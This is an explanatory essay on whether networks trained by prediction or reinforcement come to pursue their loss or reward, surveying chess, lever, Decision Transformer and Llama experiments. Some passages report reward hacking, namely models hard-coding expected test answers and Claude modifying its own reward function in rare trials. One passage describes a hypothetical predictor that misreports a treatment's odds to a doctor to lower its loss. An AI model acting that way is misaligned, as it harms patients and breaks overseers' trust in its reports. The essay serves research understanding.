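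The definition of a reward optimizer has to be adapted before it applies to loss. By analogy, a loss optimizer would reliably choose a low loss over an accurate prediction when it could have only one of them. On a fixed record, that choice never arises, because the loss measures how well the probabilities fit the record. A driving network that aimed at a low loss and one that only predicted the driver's steering could output the same probabilities in every frame. We could tell them apart only if the network could change the record, interfere with the loss calculation or influence what it has to predict next.

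Pretraining gives a network no practice at influencing what it has to predict. Suppose half the entries in a collection begin with "Once", always followed by "upon", and the other half begin with "Roll:", followed by the result of an eight-sided die. The lowest possible average loss on the first token is 0.69. On the second token, it is 0 after "Once" and ln 8, or 2.08, after "Roll:", so the average total for the two tokens is 1.73.

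A network might favor "Once" to avoid the die. The table compares the loss on recorded entries with the loss when the network writes each opening itself and someone rolls a real die whenever it writes "Roll:".

| Probability of "Once" | Average loss on recorded entries | Average loss when the network writes the opening |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| 0.9 | 2.24 | 0.53 |

Favoring "Once" cuts the loss by more than two thirds when the network writes the opening itself. With teacher forcing on recorded entries, half the entries contain a die roll whatever the network predicts, so favoring "Once" only makes the first prediction worse, and pretraining pushes its probability back to 0.5.

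A finished model could still pursue its training objective even though no loss is computed when it writes, just as people pursue plenty of things that nobody measures. But in this example, a network that had come to aim at predictable text would write "Once upon" almost every time, whereas a well-trained network that samples from its own probabilities writes "Roll:" half the time.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that training on historical data doesn't determine whether a model will take the influence of its own predictions into account. The model's predictions never influenced the data, so it had no incentive to consider their effects. But the data also contain no cases in which a prediction should have had an effect and didn't, so it had no incentive to ignore them either. Its behavior once people act on its predictions therefore depends on how it generalizes.

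The paper gives the example of a model that learns from past stock prices and then advises investors who trade on its forecasts. A forecast of a fall could cause a sell-off that makes it true. If several forecasts would fulfill themselves, a model that chose among them by expected accuracy would favor those that make the world easier to predict.

### Predictions that change what comes next

Researchers call this *performative prediction*, which *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes as prediction that can change what it predicts. *Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) argues that language models already act on the world through their outputs. People publish model-written text and carry out plans that models suggest. These effects can influence a later model if developers train it on web pages containing model output, fine-tune it on conversations with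 users, or update it continuously from users' replies.

Kulveit and colleagues draw on active inference, the theory that living things reduce prediction errors both by revising their expectations and by changing their surroundings. They predict that as this feedback tightens, language models will learn to change the world to match their predictions.

For that to happen, training would have to credit an output with its effect on later losses, and ordinary supervised updates don't do this. Suppose the network that writes its own openings also trains on the resulting entries. Its loss would fall if it wrote "Once" more often. But the loss on a die roll adjusts only the probabilities of the eight results, and the program treats the opening as given. The average update to the opening is zero, as it is for any policy trained to imitate its own outputs.

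*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) proves a version of this for repeated retraining. With unlimited data, each round of cross-entropy training reproduces the distribution of its data exactly, so a model that trains only on its own output doesn't change. Adding real data moves it toward the real distribution. If 10% of the data in each round is fresh human text and the rest comes from the latest model, the gap between the model and human text shrinks by 10% per round, to about a tenth of its original size after 22 rounds. If developers also keep all the old data in the training set, the gap still closes, but far more slowly.

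Hardt distinguishes a stable predictor, which would not change if retrained on the data it brings about, from an optimal predictor, which has the lowest possible loss on the data it brings about. In the die example, every probability of "Once" is stable, but only a probability of 1 is optimal. Retraining leaves the network at 0.5, whereas a system that pursued low loss would move to 1.

With limited data, chance can also make the text easier to predict. If the network retrained on only two of its own entries, both would have the same opening half the time, and the other opening would then disappear for good. But chance is as likely to leave only "Roll:" as only "Once", while a network pursuing a low loss would keep "Once".

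*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests whether learners exploit their influence on later data. Its simplest learner consists of two adjustable numbers, its predictions for two random targets that each average zero. The most accurate prediction is 0 for both, but predicting more than 0.5 for one target removes all variation from the other on the next step. If both targets have a variance of 1, a prediction just above 0.5 raises the average squared error on the first target from 1 to 1.25 and lowers the later error on the second from 1 to 0, so the total falls from 2 to 1.25.

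Learners that used ordinary gradient descent almost never exploited this, even though the incentive was present. Many did exploit it once the researchers added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner that happens to predict more than 0.5 then has an easier second target and a better score, so the program is more likely to copy it. Larger populations and more frequent copying made the behavior more common.

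A reinforcement learning test shows that influence can sometimes be reinforced without this outer selection. The learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, so cooperating lowers its reward now but raises it in the next round. The researchers set it to value only the current round, in which defecting always earns more. Yet in three of five runs, a Q-learning agent kept cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time. It usually repeated its last action, so cooperation tended to coincide with the benefit of having cooperated one round earlier.

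Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service in which showing an article increases readers' interest in its topic and can drive away readers who dislike it. Population-based training made the recommender's predictions more accurate but also made readers' interests and the mix of readers change faster. Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that they don't benefit from their own earlier influence, worked well in the two simple tests but poorly in the news simulation.

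These experiments show that supervised updates are no guarantee against a learner influencing later data if the surrounding procedure favors that influence. They don't show a predictor pursuing its loss, because the two-number learner has nowhere to represent a loss and the selection happens in the copying step. A company that compares several recommenders on live users and keeps the most accurate one runs the same kind of selection step.

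Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists other ways a predictor could come to steer outcomes, including learning to search through possible predictions and choose one by its expected score. An example that Hudson takes from earlier work shows what this could lead to. In a medical version of it, a doctor asks a model about two treatments and will choose the one the model rates more likely to work. The first works half the time and the second a quarter of the time. If the model reports these chances accurately, the doctor chooses the first treatment, and the expected loss is 0.69. If the model falsely gives the first treatment only a 20% chance, the doctor chooses the second, which lowers the expected loss to 0.56 but halves the patient's chance of recovery.

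Training on old medical records would not teach a model to misreport in this way, because its forecasts don't change the records. Misreporting benefits only a model that chooses forecasts by their expected score. Hudson proposes scoring two predictors against each other, so that neither gains an advantage from a more predictable outcome.

### A network that learns to follow reward

REINFORCE can train a simple network with no input to pull the left of two levers when only that lever gives a reward. If engineers then freeze the weights and move the reward to the right lever, the network keeps pulling left indefinitely. Critics of Turner's argument have described a different network that does follow reward, even though its training method does no planning.

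Next, they train a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. Its training includes many such swaps, and its input includes its past rewards. With its weights frozen, it pulls the wrong lever a few times after a swap, then switches to the other. REINFORCE contains no model of the levers, but the best policy here has to infer from recent payoffs whether a swap has happened, and training can find that policy. Restricting the argument to model-free training therefore doesn't restrict what the trained network can do. Turner's evolutionary example supports the critics here, because evolution has no foresight but produced people who plan.

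A reply in the forum thread *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* calls results like this basic theory. A network that isn't shown which lever gives reward needs a policy that depends on what has happened so far. This explains why the behavior appears, but the network still follows reward when its weights are frozen. It is harder to say whether the network is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because the levers involve no task apart from getting reward. To apply the definition, researchers would have to train such a network on a separate task, with its score in the input, and then make the score and the task conflict.

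Pretraining is partly similar, since a language model can use its earlier mistakes to adapt to an unusual author while its weights stay fixed. It can do this because each recorded token becomes part of the next input. This improves its predictions, but the model can't change the recorded text to make it easier to predict.

The critics also claim that the choice between cross-entropy and PPO makes little difference to whether a network becomes an agent. In their view, it becomes one if it is large enough, trains for long enough and learns from data that agents produced. A large network will learn to imitate planning from text by people who plan, but not from random strings. The idea is plausible, and researchers have found features resembling temporal-difference errors inside the language model Llama.

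Suppose a network learns by cross-entropy to predict the choices of people playing with the two levers, and its input includes their past payoffs. If the players switch levers after five failures, the network will learn to do the same, without ever having earned a payoff. If they stay with the left lever out of loyalty, the network will learn to stay too, and its loss will be just as low. Supervised training can therefore produce a network that follows reward, but the network copies this behavior from the players, none of whom was trying to be easy to predict. The critics' argument is a reason to check whether imitators pursue objectives, but not to expect that they pursue the loss.

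### What Turner later revised

In a 2022 essay, Turner doubted that an agent would think about reward early in training. Turner argued that an agent that puts away trash in a blue room might just as well start thinking about blue walls. Turner later withdrew this argument because language models know what reward is before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward that they already have. A model may also have picked up the stereotype that clever AI systems pursue reward, and may act that way as a result. Turner adds that developers could probably produce a reward optimizer on purpose, perhaps just by telling a model to prioritize reward.

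Turner still predicts that standard reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimizer spontaneously. He distinguishes reward optimization from *specification gaming*, in which a model earns a high score through an unintended solution. For example, a model might write a program that contains the expected test answers instead of solving the problem. Turner agrees that models do this often.

In Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* experiment, Claude modified its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. Turner cites this as evidence that models don't pursue the reward signal itself. It is weak evidence against other forms of reward-seeking, because a model could choose its answers for the sake of reward without touching the reward function. Turner concedes that nobody knows how to test for this reliably. Even when a model's written reasoning mentions getting a higher reward, the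 phrase may just refer to doing well.

Pretraining data includes text about training losses, so a pretrained model could in principle compute something like "choose the prediction that lowers the loss". During pretraining, this would be an extra step, because the network would still have to work out which token is likely to come next. An update would strengthen the extra step only if it improved that prediction. Turner's concession matters more for later training that scores a model's own answers.

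### Traces of the loss in behavior

A training objective can influence a network's mistakes even if the network doesn't pursue it. In *Embers of autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave language models tasks in which the probability of a text should be irrelevant. One task was to decode rot-13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so every coded message has exactly one correct solution. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the solution was a likely English sentence, but 13% when it was an unlikely sequence of words. When it had to put a reversed list of words back in order, its accuracy was 97% for likely sentences and 53% for unlikely sequences.

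Accuracy also depended on how common the task was. The decoding procedure is the same for every shift, but GPT-4 decoded at least half the messages for shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common in web text, and under 3% for each of the other shifts.

McCoy and colleagues explain these effects with Bayes' rule. A model that is unsure how to decode a message will also rely on how likely each candidate answer is as text. In one message, the correct solution said that names "were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead. Suppose the coded letters fit "chanted" nine times better, but "changed" is fifty times more likely in the sentence. The combined odds are then 50 to 9 in favor of "changed", a probability of about 85%.

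Nobody was calculating a loss when GPT-4 wrote "changed", and if the same puzzle had appeared in a training text with its correct solution, favoring "changed" would have raised the loss. Favoring likely words helped with most text in pretraining, and the model also did it here, where it didn't help. McCoy and colleagues compare this to the human drive for sweet and fatty food, which causes problems where such food is easy to get. They describe next-word prediction as the system's goal, but their explanation requires only that it shaped the system. They also note that any system that models the distribution of text would probably show some of the same effects, so the results don't show that the effects are specific to the next-token loss.

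The same group repeated some of the tests on o1, a 2024 OpenAI model that had also learned to solve reasoning problems through reinforcement learning. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), o1's accuracy on the cipher was 47% for the least likely solutions and 92% for the most likely. The model also tended to use more reasoning tokens when the answer was unlikely. It handled common and rare versions of tasks about equally well until the researchers made some of them harder. For example, when the words it had to sort all began with the same letter, it did better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order.

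Models have improved greatly since then, so these figures may overstate the effect today. McCoy and colleagues suggest that o1's bias toward likely text could arise when it generates each token or when it chooses between lines of reasoning. Pretraining is the more natural explanation for the bias, because a reward for correct answers does not directly favor likely wording. However, OpenAI has not published enough about o1's training for outsiders to check.

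## Systems that separate the training signal from the way actions are chosen

Nobody designed the computation that a pretrained language model uses to produce its next token, so it is hard to tell whether that computation involves anything like a value. In some other systems, engineers wrote the rule for choosing actions, so we can use those systems to check whether the kind of training determines how a system chooses.

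Training with labels (instructive) and training with rewards (evaluative) can each produce a system that compares value estimates when it acts, or one that maps the situation directly to an action.

| Training | Chooses by comparing value estimates | Chooses without value estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Instructive | Chess network that learns an engine's estimated chances of winning | Chess network that learns the engine's best move; Decision Transformer (borderline) |
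| Evaluative | Q-learning | REINFORCE without a critic |

Q-learning uses rewards to estimate a Q-value for each action and picks the action with the highest one. Decision Transformer imitates recorded actions but takes a desired total reward as an extra input.

### Three ways to learn from a chess engine

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, built both kinds of chess network. They analyzed the positions from 10 million games on the website Lichess with Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that searches possible continuations and estimates the chance of winning. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each position and another 50 on each legal move, producing about 530 million estimates for positions and 15.3 billion for moves.

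The researchers then trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, on three different targets:

- **The best move.** The network receives a position and gives a probability to each possible move. It plays the legal move with the highest probability. This is behavior cloning with Stockfish as the demonstrator.
- **The value of a position.** The network estimates the chance of winning for the player whose turn it is. To choose a move, a program tries every legal move, has the network rate the resulting positions, and plays the move that leaves the opponent with the lowest chance.
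- **The value of each move.** The network receives a position together with one candidate move and estimates the chance of winning after it. The program repeats this for every legal move and plays the one with the highest estimate.

Training was supervised in all three cases. The value networks divide the range from 0 to 100% into bins and learn to predict which bin contains Stockfish's estimate, much as a language model learns to predict the next token. No network played a game or earned a reward during training.

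The table compares networks with 9 million parameters. The ratings are Elo points above the cloned network and come from tournaments among the three networks. A puzzle counted as solved only if the network found the whole sequence of correct moves.

| Training target | Puzzles solved | Stockfish's best move found | Rating, same 1 million games | Rating, 40 million examples each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
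| Value of each move | 83.3% | 63.0% | +492 | +252 |
| Value of a position | 77.5% | 58.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Best move | 65.7% | 56.7% | 0 | 0 |

A million games contain about 55 million positions but 1.6 billion legal moves, so the move-value network had roughly 30 times as much training data as the others. When Ruoss and colleagues gave every network 40 million examples, the two value networks became about equally strong and still beat the clone easily. Under the standard Elo formula, a 252-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 81%.

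Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the clone does worse because its labels contain less information. Suppose Stockfish gives three moves winning chances of 55%, 54% and 10%. The clone's label is only the best move, so it can't learn from this example that the second move is nearly as good and the third is a blunder. They suspect that training on Stockfish's full distribution over moves would largely close the gap, but they did not test this.

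If they are right, the clone's weakness comes from its labels, and a network could play about as well without comparing values. The value networks also use more computation, because the program runs them once for each legal move, or about 30 times in a typical position, and runs the clone only once. So the experiment shows that supervised training can produce both kinds of player, but not how much comparing values adds to playing strength.

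With more parameters and data, the value-based approach reached grandmaster level in blitz games against people on Lichess. A move-value network with 270 million parameters was rated 2895 against people, but only 2299 against other bots.

The clone and the move-value network differ in what their outputs mean. When Ruoss and colleagues let the networks choose from all 1,968 moves in their vocabulary, legal or not, the clone picked a legal move at least 99.5% of the time on each of three sets of positions. The move-value network did so at most 10.5% of the time. The clone learns to avoid illegal moves because Stockfish never plays them. Stockfish also assigns them no value, so the move-value network's estimates for them are arbitrary.

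Engineers can also edit a value estimate before it is used to choose a move. The networks receive only the current board as input, so they can't detect when a move would repeat a position for the third time and produce a draw. Ruoss and colleagues therefore had the program set that move's winning chance to 50% before choosing. The program then avoids the draw when it has better options and plays for it when it is losing. Lowering the move's probability in the cloned network would discourage the draw in both situations.

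### One network, two ways of choosing

A single network can support both kinds of choice. For *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 256 million positions from human chess games. One output, the policy head, predicts the move that a player with a given rating will make. Another, the value head, predicts the result if such players continue the game, which it can learn because the records include the games' results.

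The researchers used the value head to advise people. When the value head rates another move well above the one a player would probably make, the program can recommend that move. In simulations with only a few recommendations per game, this advice helped more than Stockfish's best moves, which can lead to positions too difficult for the player. In 600 games with 20 human players, it improved the results of weaker and intermediate players and did as well as Stockfish's advice for strong players.

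The same frozen weights produce value-free choices if a program plays the policy head's most likely move, and value-based choices if the program compares the value head's estimates, so we can't classify this network without knowing which output the program uses.

AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, which learned by playing against themselves, allow the same comparison. Ruoss and colleagues switched off both programs' search and had each choose moves using either its policy output or its value output. AlphaZero solved 56.1% of the puzzles with its policy output and 82.0% by comparing values. Leela solved 88.6% with its policy output and 95.9% by comparing values. AlphaZero's policy output is a mixed case because it learns to copy the moves that its own value-guided search preferred.

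### Asking an imitator for a high score

Ordinary behavior cloning treats every recorded action as correct, so mediocre runs are poor training examples. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (2019) starts from the idea that such a run is still a perfect example of how to earn the score it earned. A network that receives the score as an input can therefore learn from both good and bad runs.

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applies this principle to a transformer. For each recorded action, the network receives the recent situations and actions along with the *return-to-go*, which is the total reward from that moment to the end of the run. It learns to predict the action with an ordinary supervised loss. When the system acts, a user enters the total reward they want, and the program subtracts each reward as it arrives. If the user asks for 100 and the first action earns 10, the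 network's next target is 90.

For the Atari games, Chen and colleagues also trained the same network without the return-to-go, which makes it a plain clone. On a scale where a professional gamer scores 100, the clone scored 138.9 on Breakout and Decision Transformer scored 267.5, though results varied widely over three runs. On Qbert, the clone scored 17.3, about the same as Decision Transformer's 15.4. Across nine datasets of simulated robots learning to move, Decision Transformer averaged 74.7, cloning averaged 46.4, and Conservative Q-Learning, a value-based method, averaged 63.9.

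Bayes' rule gives the policy that this training aims at, as *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out. For a target return R, the probability of action a is

π(a | R) = recorded frequency of a × P(R | a) / P(R)

Training therefore favors actions that make the requested return more likely. In the filtering example, the left lever paid out half the time and the right lever always paid out. If a user asks for a payout, the probability of pulling the right lever is 0.5 × 1 / 0.75, or 2/3, the same as for a clone trained only on the pulls that paid. A learner that compared the levers' values would pull the right one every time.

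The network's probabilities still contain information about value. Dividing them by 0.5, the frequency of each lever in the recorded data, gives 4/3 for the right lever and 2/3 for the left, so anyone who knows those frequencies can work out that the right lever is twice as likely to pay. But the network can learn that right accounts for two thirds of the pulls that paid without calculating either lever's chance of paying.

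Asking for a high return is also different from choosing the action with the highest expected return. Suppose the main road always saves a driver 6 minutes, while a shortcut saves 10 minutes one time in ten and nothing otherwise. In the records, only drivers who took the shortcut saved 10 minutes. The network will take the main road if the user asks to save 6 minutes, but if the user asks for 10, it will always take the shortcut and save 1 minute on average.

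*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) traces such failures to a mismatch between the condition and the real objective. When the two match, conditioning on success improves on the recorded policy, as it does with the levers, but sometimes only slightly. In *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) found that return conditioning produces the best policy only under stronger assumptions than methods such as Q-learning need.

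Decision Transformer is a borderline case because its choice of action depends on a target for future reward. Changing the target from 10 to 6 changes the road it takes without any retraining, which is impossible with an ordinary clone. But the user sets this target, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly describes it as a behavioral target rather than an estimated value. Decision Transformer never compares forecasts for different actions, so it belongs with the systems that choose without value estimates.

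The network receives the return-to-go as an input, which is the total reward the recorded agent went on to collect. The training label is the recorded action, whatever the network predicts.

### Learning from reward, with and without values

In Q-learning, the learner takes an action, receives a reward and computes a target for that action's Q-value. The target is the reward plus the highest Q-value available in the next situation, usually discounted. Training reduces the temporal-difference error, which is the difference between the target and the old estimate. The learner picks the action with the highest Q-value, apart from some exploration.

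Deep Q-learning usually trains a network to reduce the square of this error. *Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) replaced the squared error with cross-entropy. In one version, a target of 7.3 becomes a label with a probability of 0.7 on the value 7 and 0.3 on the value 8, and the network learns to match those probabilities. A version that spreads the label over about six neighboring values worked best overall. It improved performance by 30% on Atari games with one large architecture and by 67% on a robotics task.

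Training with cross-entropy is therefore no evidence that a network is imitating anyone. Here, the labels depend on rewards, and the softmax gives the probability of each possible value of an action, rather than the probability of each action.

REINFORCE without a critic also learns from reward, but the trained network only maps a situation to action probabilities. *Value-free reinforcement learning* (Bennett, Niv and Langdon, 2021) proposes policy gradient methods as a model of how animals and people learn from reward, and argues that these methods explain a range of behavioral and neural findings more simply than models that compare learned values.

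*The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (Hayden and Niv, 2021) gives an example that shows why such a policy doesn't contain a list of values. Four actions produce 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. If the learner starts with equal probabilities, the average reward is 2.25 drops. With a learning rate of 1, the average REINFORCE step lowers the first two logits by 0.31 and 0.06 and raises the other two by 0.19 each. Random sampling can then favor one of the two best actions until the learner almost always chooses it, even though both produce 3 drops.

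At that point, the weights might be 0, 0, 1 and 0. They no longer show that the fourth action is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first. If the third action became unavailable, a Q-learner with estimates of 1, 2, 3 and 3 would switch to the fourth. The other learner would have equal weights for the remaining three actions, so it would have to learn again which to choose.

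Hayden and Niv describe an actor-critic, which pairs a policy with a critic. The critic estimates the value of each situation, not of each action, and its prediction errors train the policy. The policy doesn't use the critic to choose actions, so engineers could delete the critic after training without changing what the policy does.

There is some evidence that animals learn this way. *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* (2023) compared a REINFORCE-type model with a value-learning model that had the same number of adjustable parameters. The REINFORCE-type model fit the learning of nine mice significantly better. This comparison covers only two models, and other value-learning models might fit better.

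Hayden and Niv also cite an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues in which people learned about two pairs of options. One pair sometimes gave rewards, and the other sometimes gave punishments. When participants later chose between the worse option from the rewarding pair and the better option from the punishing pair, they tended to choose the latter, even though it had the lower value. A learner that stores only preferences within each pair would do this, because it would have learned to avoid the first option and choose the second. But a learner that stores each option's value relative to the other option in its pair could make the same choice. Hayden and Niv acknowledge that similar value-based models can explain other effects of context on choice.

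### Value-free training and value-free choice

Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, object to calling policy gradient methods value-free. They accept that these methods can act without value estimates but argue that the methods need values to learn. Suppose a driver receives a reward of 1 immediately and −3 later for turning left, and 0 immediately and 2 later for going straight. Training on the immediate reward alone would favor left. REINFORCE instead adds up all the reward that follows each action, which gives −2 for left and 2 for straight.

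Such a total is a single-sample estimate of the action's Q-value. Fox and Loewenstein call it "volatile" because the learner uses it for an update and then discards it, whereas a Q-learner keeps its estimates and uses them to choose actions. They add that the distinction is easy to miss in experiments where each choice is a complete task, such as pulling a lever, because the immediate reward is then the whole return.

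Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making and intersystem competition*, reaches a similar conclusion by separating a learning phase from a decision phase. Q-learning compares values in the decision phase. Policy gradient methods use them only in the learning phase, where total reward determines how far each action's probability moves. Sripada concludes that all reinforcement learning relies on value.

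Sripada also argues, less convincingly, that an optimal policy conveys information about value because it shows which actions maximize expected reward. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the optimal policy plays each move a third of the time. But a clone of an optimal player would have the same policy, even if its training had involved no rewards. If conveying this information made a policy value-based, any good policy would qualify, however it was trained.

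The two sides largely agree about how policy gradient methods work. Sripada accepts that these methods don't compare the sizes of values when choosing an action, and Bennett and colleagues describe them as a form of reinforcement learning, so their account also includes reward. The two sides disagree mostly about whether "value-free" describes how a system learns or how it chooses.

Fox and Loewenstein argue that a model of an animal has to include the whole learning algorithm, since the animal keeps learning as it acts. That is reasonable for a mouse in an experiment, but a deployed network with frozen weights no longer runs its learning algorithm, so a description of how it chooses actions can leave that algorithm out.

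A writer who calls a system value-free should specify whether the term describes its training or how it chooses actions. REINFORCE without a critic chooses actions without estimating their value, but it is trained on reward. The move-value chess network chooses moves by their estimated value and never received a reward for its own moves. "Trained without reward" describes it more accurately than "value-free training", because its training labels are value estimates.

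## Value estimates inside networks trained to predict

A network trained only to predict actions or tokens might learn to estimate values if doing so improves its predictions. Researchers look for such estimates in the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output.

Three grades of evidence can support the claim that a predictor contains value estimates. A network that has learned to predict beginners' chess moves can serve as an example.

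- Researchers can decode value information from the activations. They train a *probe*, a small separate network that takes the activations as its input, to predict who will win.
- The network's output depends on that information. When researchers alter the activations that carry it, the network predicts different moves.
- The information guides the network's own choices. When the network plays a game itself, it favors moves that lead to good results, even where a beginner would play something else.

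Decoding a value estimate from a network's activations is the weakest evidence that values guide its choices. Activations contain plenty of information that has no effect on the output, and the probe, rather than the network, learned to turn this information into a forecast. Showing that the output depends on the estimate is stronger evidence, but a pure predictor could show the same dependence. In chess, beginners usually take a queen that looks undefended, so a network predicting their moves might estimate how good the capture looks to a beginner. If the capture loses the game, the network will still predict it, because it is using the beginner's mistaken evaluation. To show that values guide the network's own choices, researchers need cases like this one, where the usual choice and the best choice differ.

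### Imitating an algorithm while it learns

*Algorithm Distillation* shows that imitation can produce a policy that improves in response to reward. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on many separate tasks and saved each run, from the first clumsy attempts to the final skilled ones. They then trained a transformer to predict each action from a long stretch of the run before it. The loss for each action is the usual one:

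loss = −log π(recorded action | earlier observations, actions and rewards, current observation)

The rewards are part of the input. They don't affect the label, which is the algorithm's next action, and the loss doesn't give successful actions more weight.

In one task, an agent starts in the middle of a dark 9-by-9 room and can detect only its own position. It has 20 moves per episode and earns a reward of 1 whenever it reaches a hidden goal. The recorded algorithm wanders at first and later heads for the goal. To predict its later moves, the network has to use the earlier rewards to work out where the goal is and how much the algorithm has learned. Because the recorded policy keeps improving, accurate prediction requires inferring both the current policy and its next improvement. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) gives the same reason for using a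 behavior cloning loss.

Laskin and colleagues then froze the weights and tested the network on new tasks. It started with an empty history, to which it added its own actions and rewards. Its performance improved over successive episodes, although only its input changed. This worked in several environments, including a room with an invisible key and door, which could be in 6,561 combinations of places, and a three-dimensional maze shown to the network only as images.

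The training data have to show learning taking place. The researchers trained a second network in the same way on expert runs only, and it did poorly on a task with ten levers. The network trained on learning histories did well, even in a test where the even-numbered levers were usually more likely to give a reward, after training in which the odd-numbered ones usually were. The input also has to be long enough to show improvement. *Yes, Q-learning Helps Offline In-Context RL* (2025) calls it crucial that each training segment span several episodes, because a single episode may show none. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey, identifies the distribution of histories as the critical design variable.

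The distilled network follows reward because it copied an algorithm that did, just as a network trained on people's lever choices would copy how they respond to payoffs. It also learned new tasks from less data than the original algorithm needed, but this doesn't show that it pursues reward for its own sake. A network could learn faster than its source just because researchers left some episodes out of its training histories, making each recorded improvement larger.

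The behavior of a network trained to predict actions doesn't show whether it computes value estimates. Laskin and colleagues trained networks to imitate three kinds of algorithm. One keeps an average payoff for each lever, another compares Q-values, and the third is an actor-critic, whose policy chooses actions without using the critic's estimates. A network could imitate the first two by learning to compute similar estimates, or it could produce the same actions another way.

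### Learning from reward without Q-values

*Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2023) presents a related method that uses better labels. A transformer receives some recorded actions and rewards from a task, along with a current situation, and learns to predict the best action in that situation. The trained network explores when it acts in a new task, even though it was not explicitly trained to explore.

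Suppose, for example, that one of two levers gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and that each is equally likely to be the better one. Before any pulls, a network trained with cross-entropy to predict the better lever learns to give each a probability of 0.5. If it chooses levers by sampling from these probabilities, it will try both. If the left lever gives a reward on the first pull, the probability that it is the better one rises to 0.8, and a second reward from that lever raises the probability to 0.94.

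A Q-learner with the same knowledge would compare the expected payouts, which after one payout on the left are 0.68 for the left lever and 0.32 for the right. The predictor has to output 0.8 and 0.2, the chances that each lever is the better one. It can learn to do so without computing 0.68 or 0.32.

In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) trained a small three-layer transformer to predict the best move in 5-by-5 grids and branching mazes, then examined its internal workings. In a new grid, it performed almost optimally after encountering the reward only once. In more than 60% of test simulations, it took shortcuts that were not in the roundabout path it was given, compared with 2% for a random policy. Q-learning agents with the same experience did much worse.

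Fang and Rajan found that while processing each past experience, the network stored intermediate results with it, then retrieved them when it had to choose. This strategy matched neither standard model-free learning nor standard model-based planning. Reward-sensitive behavior is poor evidence that a network computes Q-values in particular, because the network may have learned another method that works as well or better on its training tasks.

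### Llama in a two-step game

Language models learn mostly from ordinary text, so signs of reinforcement learning inside them are more surprising. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 3 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on a small game described in text. The player first picks left or right and reaches either an apple or an orange, but earns no points. The player then picks left or right again and earns points. In a sample prompt, going left to the apple and then right earns 9 points, while going right to the orange and then left earns 6.

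The first choice never earns points immediately, so it separates learners that look ahead from those that don't. A myopic learner, which counts only immediate points, never learns to prefer either first move. A Q-learner also credits the first move with the points that come later. The researchers used a discount factor of 0.99, so if 9 points are available at the apple, the target for going left is 0 + 0.99 × 9, or 8.91. If the learner's previous estimate was 5, the temporal-difference (TD) error is 3.91.

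Llama played 100 independent games of 30 episodes each. The researchers chose actions at random in the first seven episodes of each game to help with exploration. After that, they sampled actions from Llama's own probabilities, with its weights frozen. Llama scored significantly above chance and often found the best route, whereas the version with 8 billion parameters did no better than chance.

Demircan and colleagues then fitted three models to Llama's choices. The table shows each model's negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to the actual choices.

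| Model of the choices | What it uses | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Immediate and later points | 2,729 |
| Myopic learning | Immediate points only | 2,864 |
| Repetition | How often each action was taken in that state | 5,745 |

The repetition model, which is close to the value-free account of habit, did worse than guessing. But this version fixed how strongly past choices affect the next one. If that strength had been adjustable, the model could always have matched guessing with a strength of zero. Demircan and colleagues suggest giving the Q-learning model a tendency to repeat, because pretrained language models often repeat themselves.

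Q-learning beat myopic learning by an average of 1.35 per game, a difference that Demircan and colleagues report as statistically significant (p = 0.001) in the 2025 conference version of the study. Llama played more like a Q-learner than like the alternatives, but the Q-learning model left much of its play unexplained. If the fit covers only the 4,600 choices that Llama made itself, guessing would score about 3,190, and the Q-learning model gave a typical choice a probability of only about 0.55.

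### A feature that resembles a TD error

Llama represents each token with 8,192 numbers at each of its 80 blocks, and a single number often contributes to several unrelated concepts. Demircan and colleagues therefore used *sparse autoencoders*, networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a small number of active features, which tend to be easier to interpret. They trained a separate autoencoder for each block and looked for features that rose and fell with the variables of their Q-learning model.

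The feature that best matched the TD error was in block 34. Its correlation with the error was 0.58, so the two shared about a third of their variation. The feature also jumped when the researchers changed the rewards or routes mid-game, as a TD error should. Other features tracked the Q-values.

Searching many features for the best match will turn up some correlations by chance, so the researchers also set the TD feature to zero before each choice. This significantly lowered Llama's scores and made its choices less like those of a Q-learner. Zeroing the feature in the same block that correlated least with the TD error did not make the choices less like a Q-learner's. When the researchers instead multiplied the TD feature by −10, features in Llama correlated much less with Q-values and TD errors.

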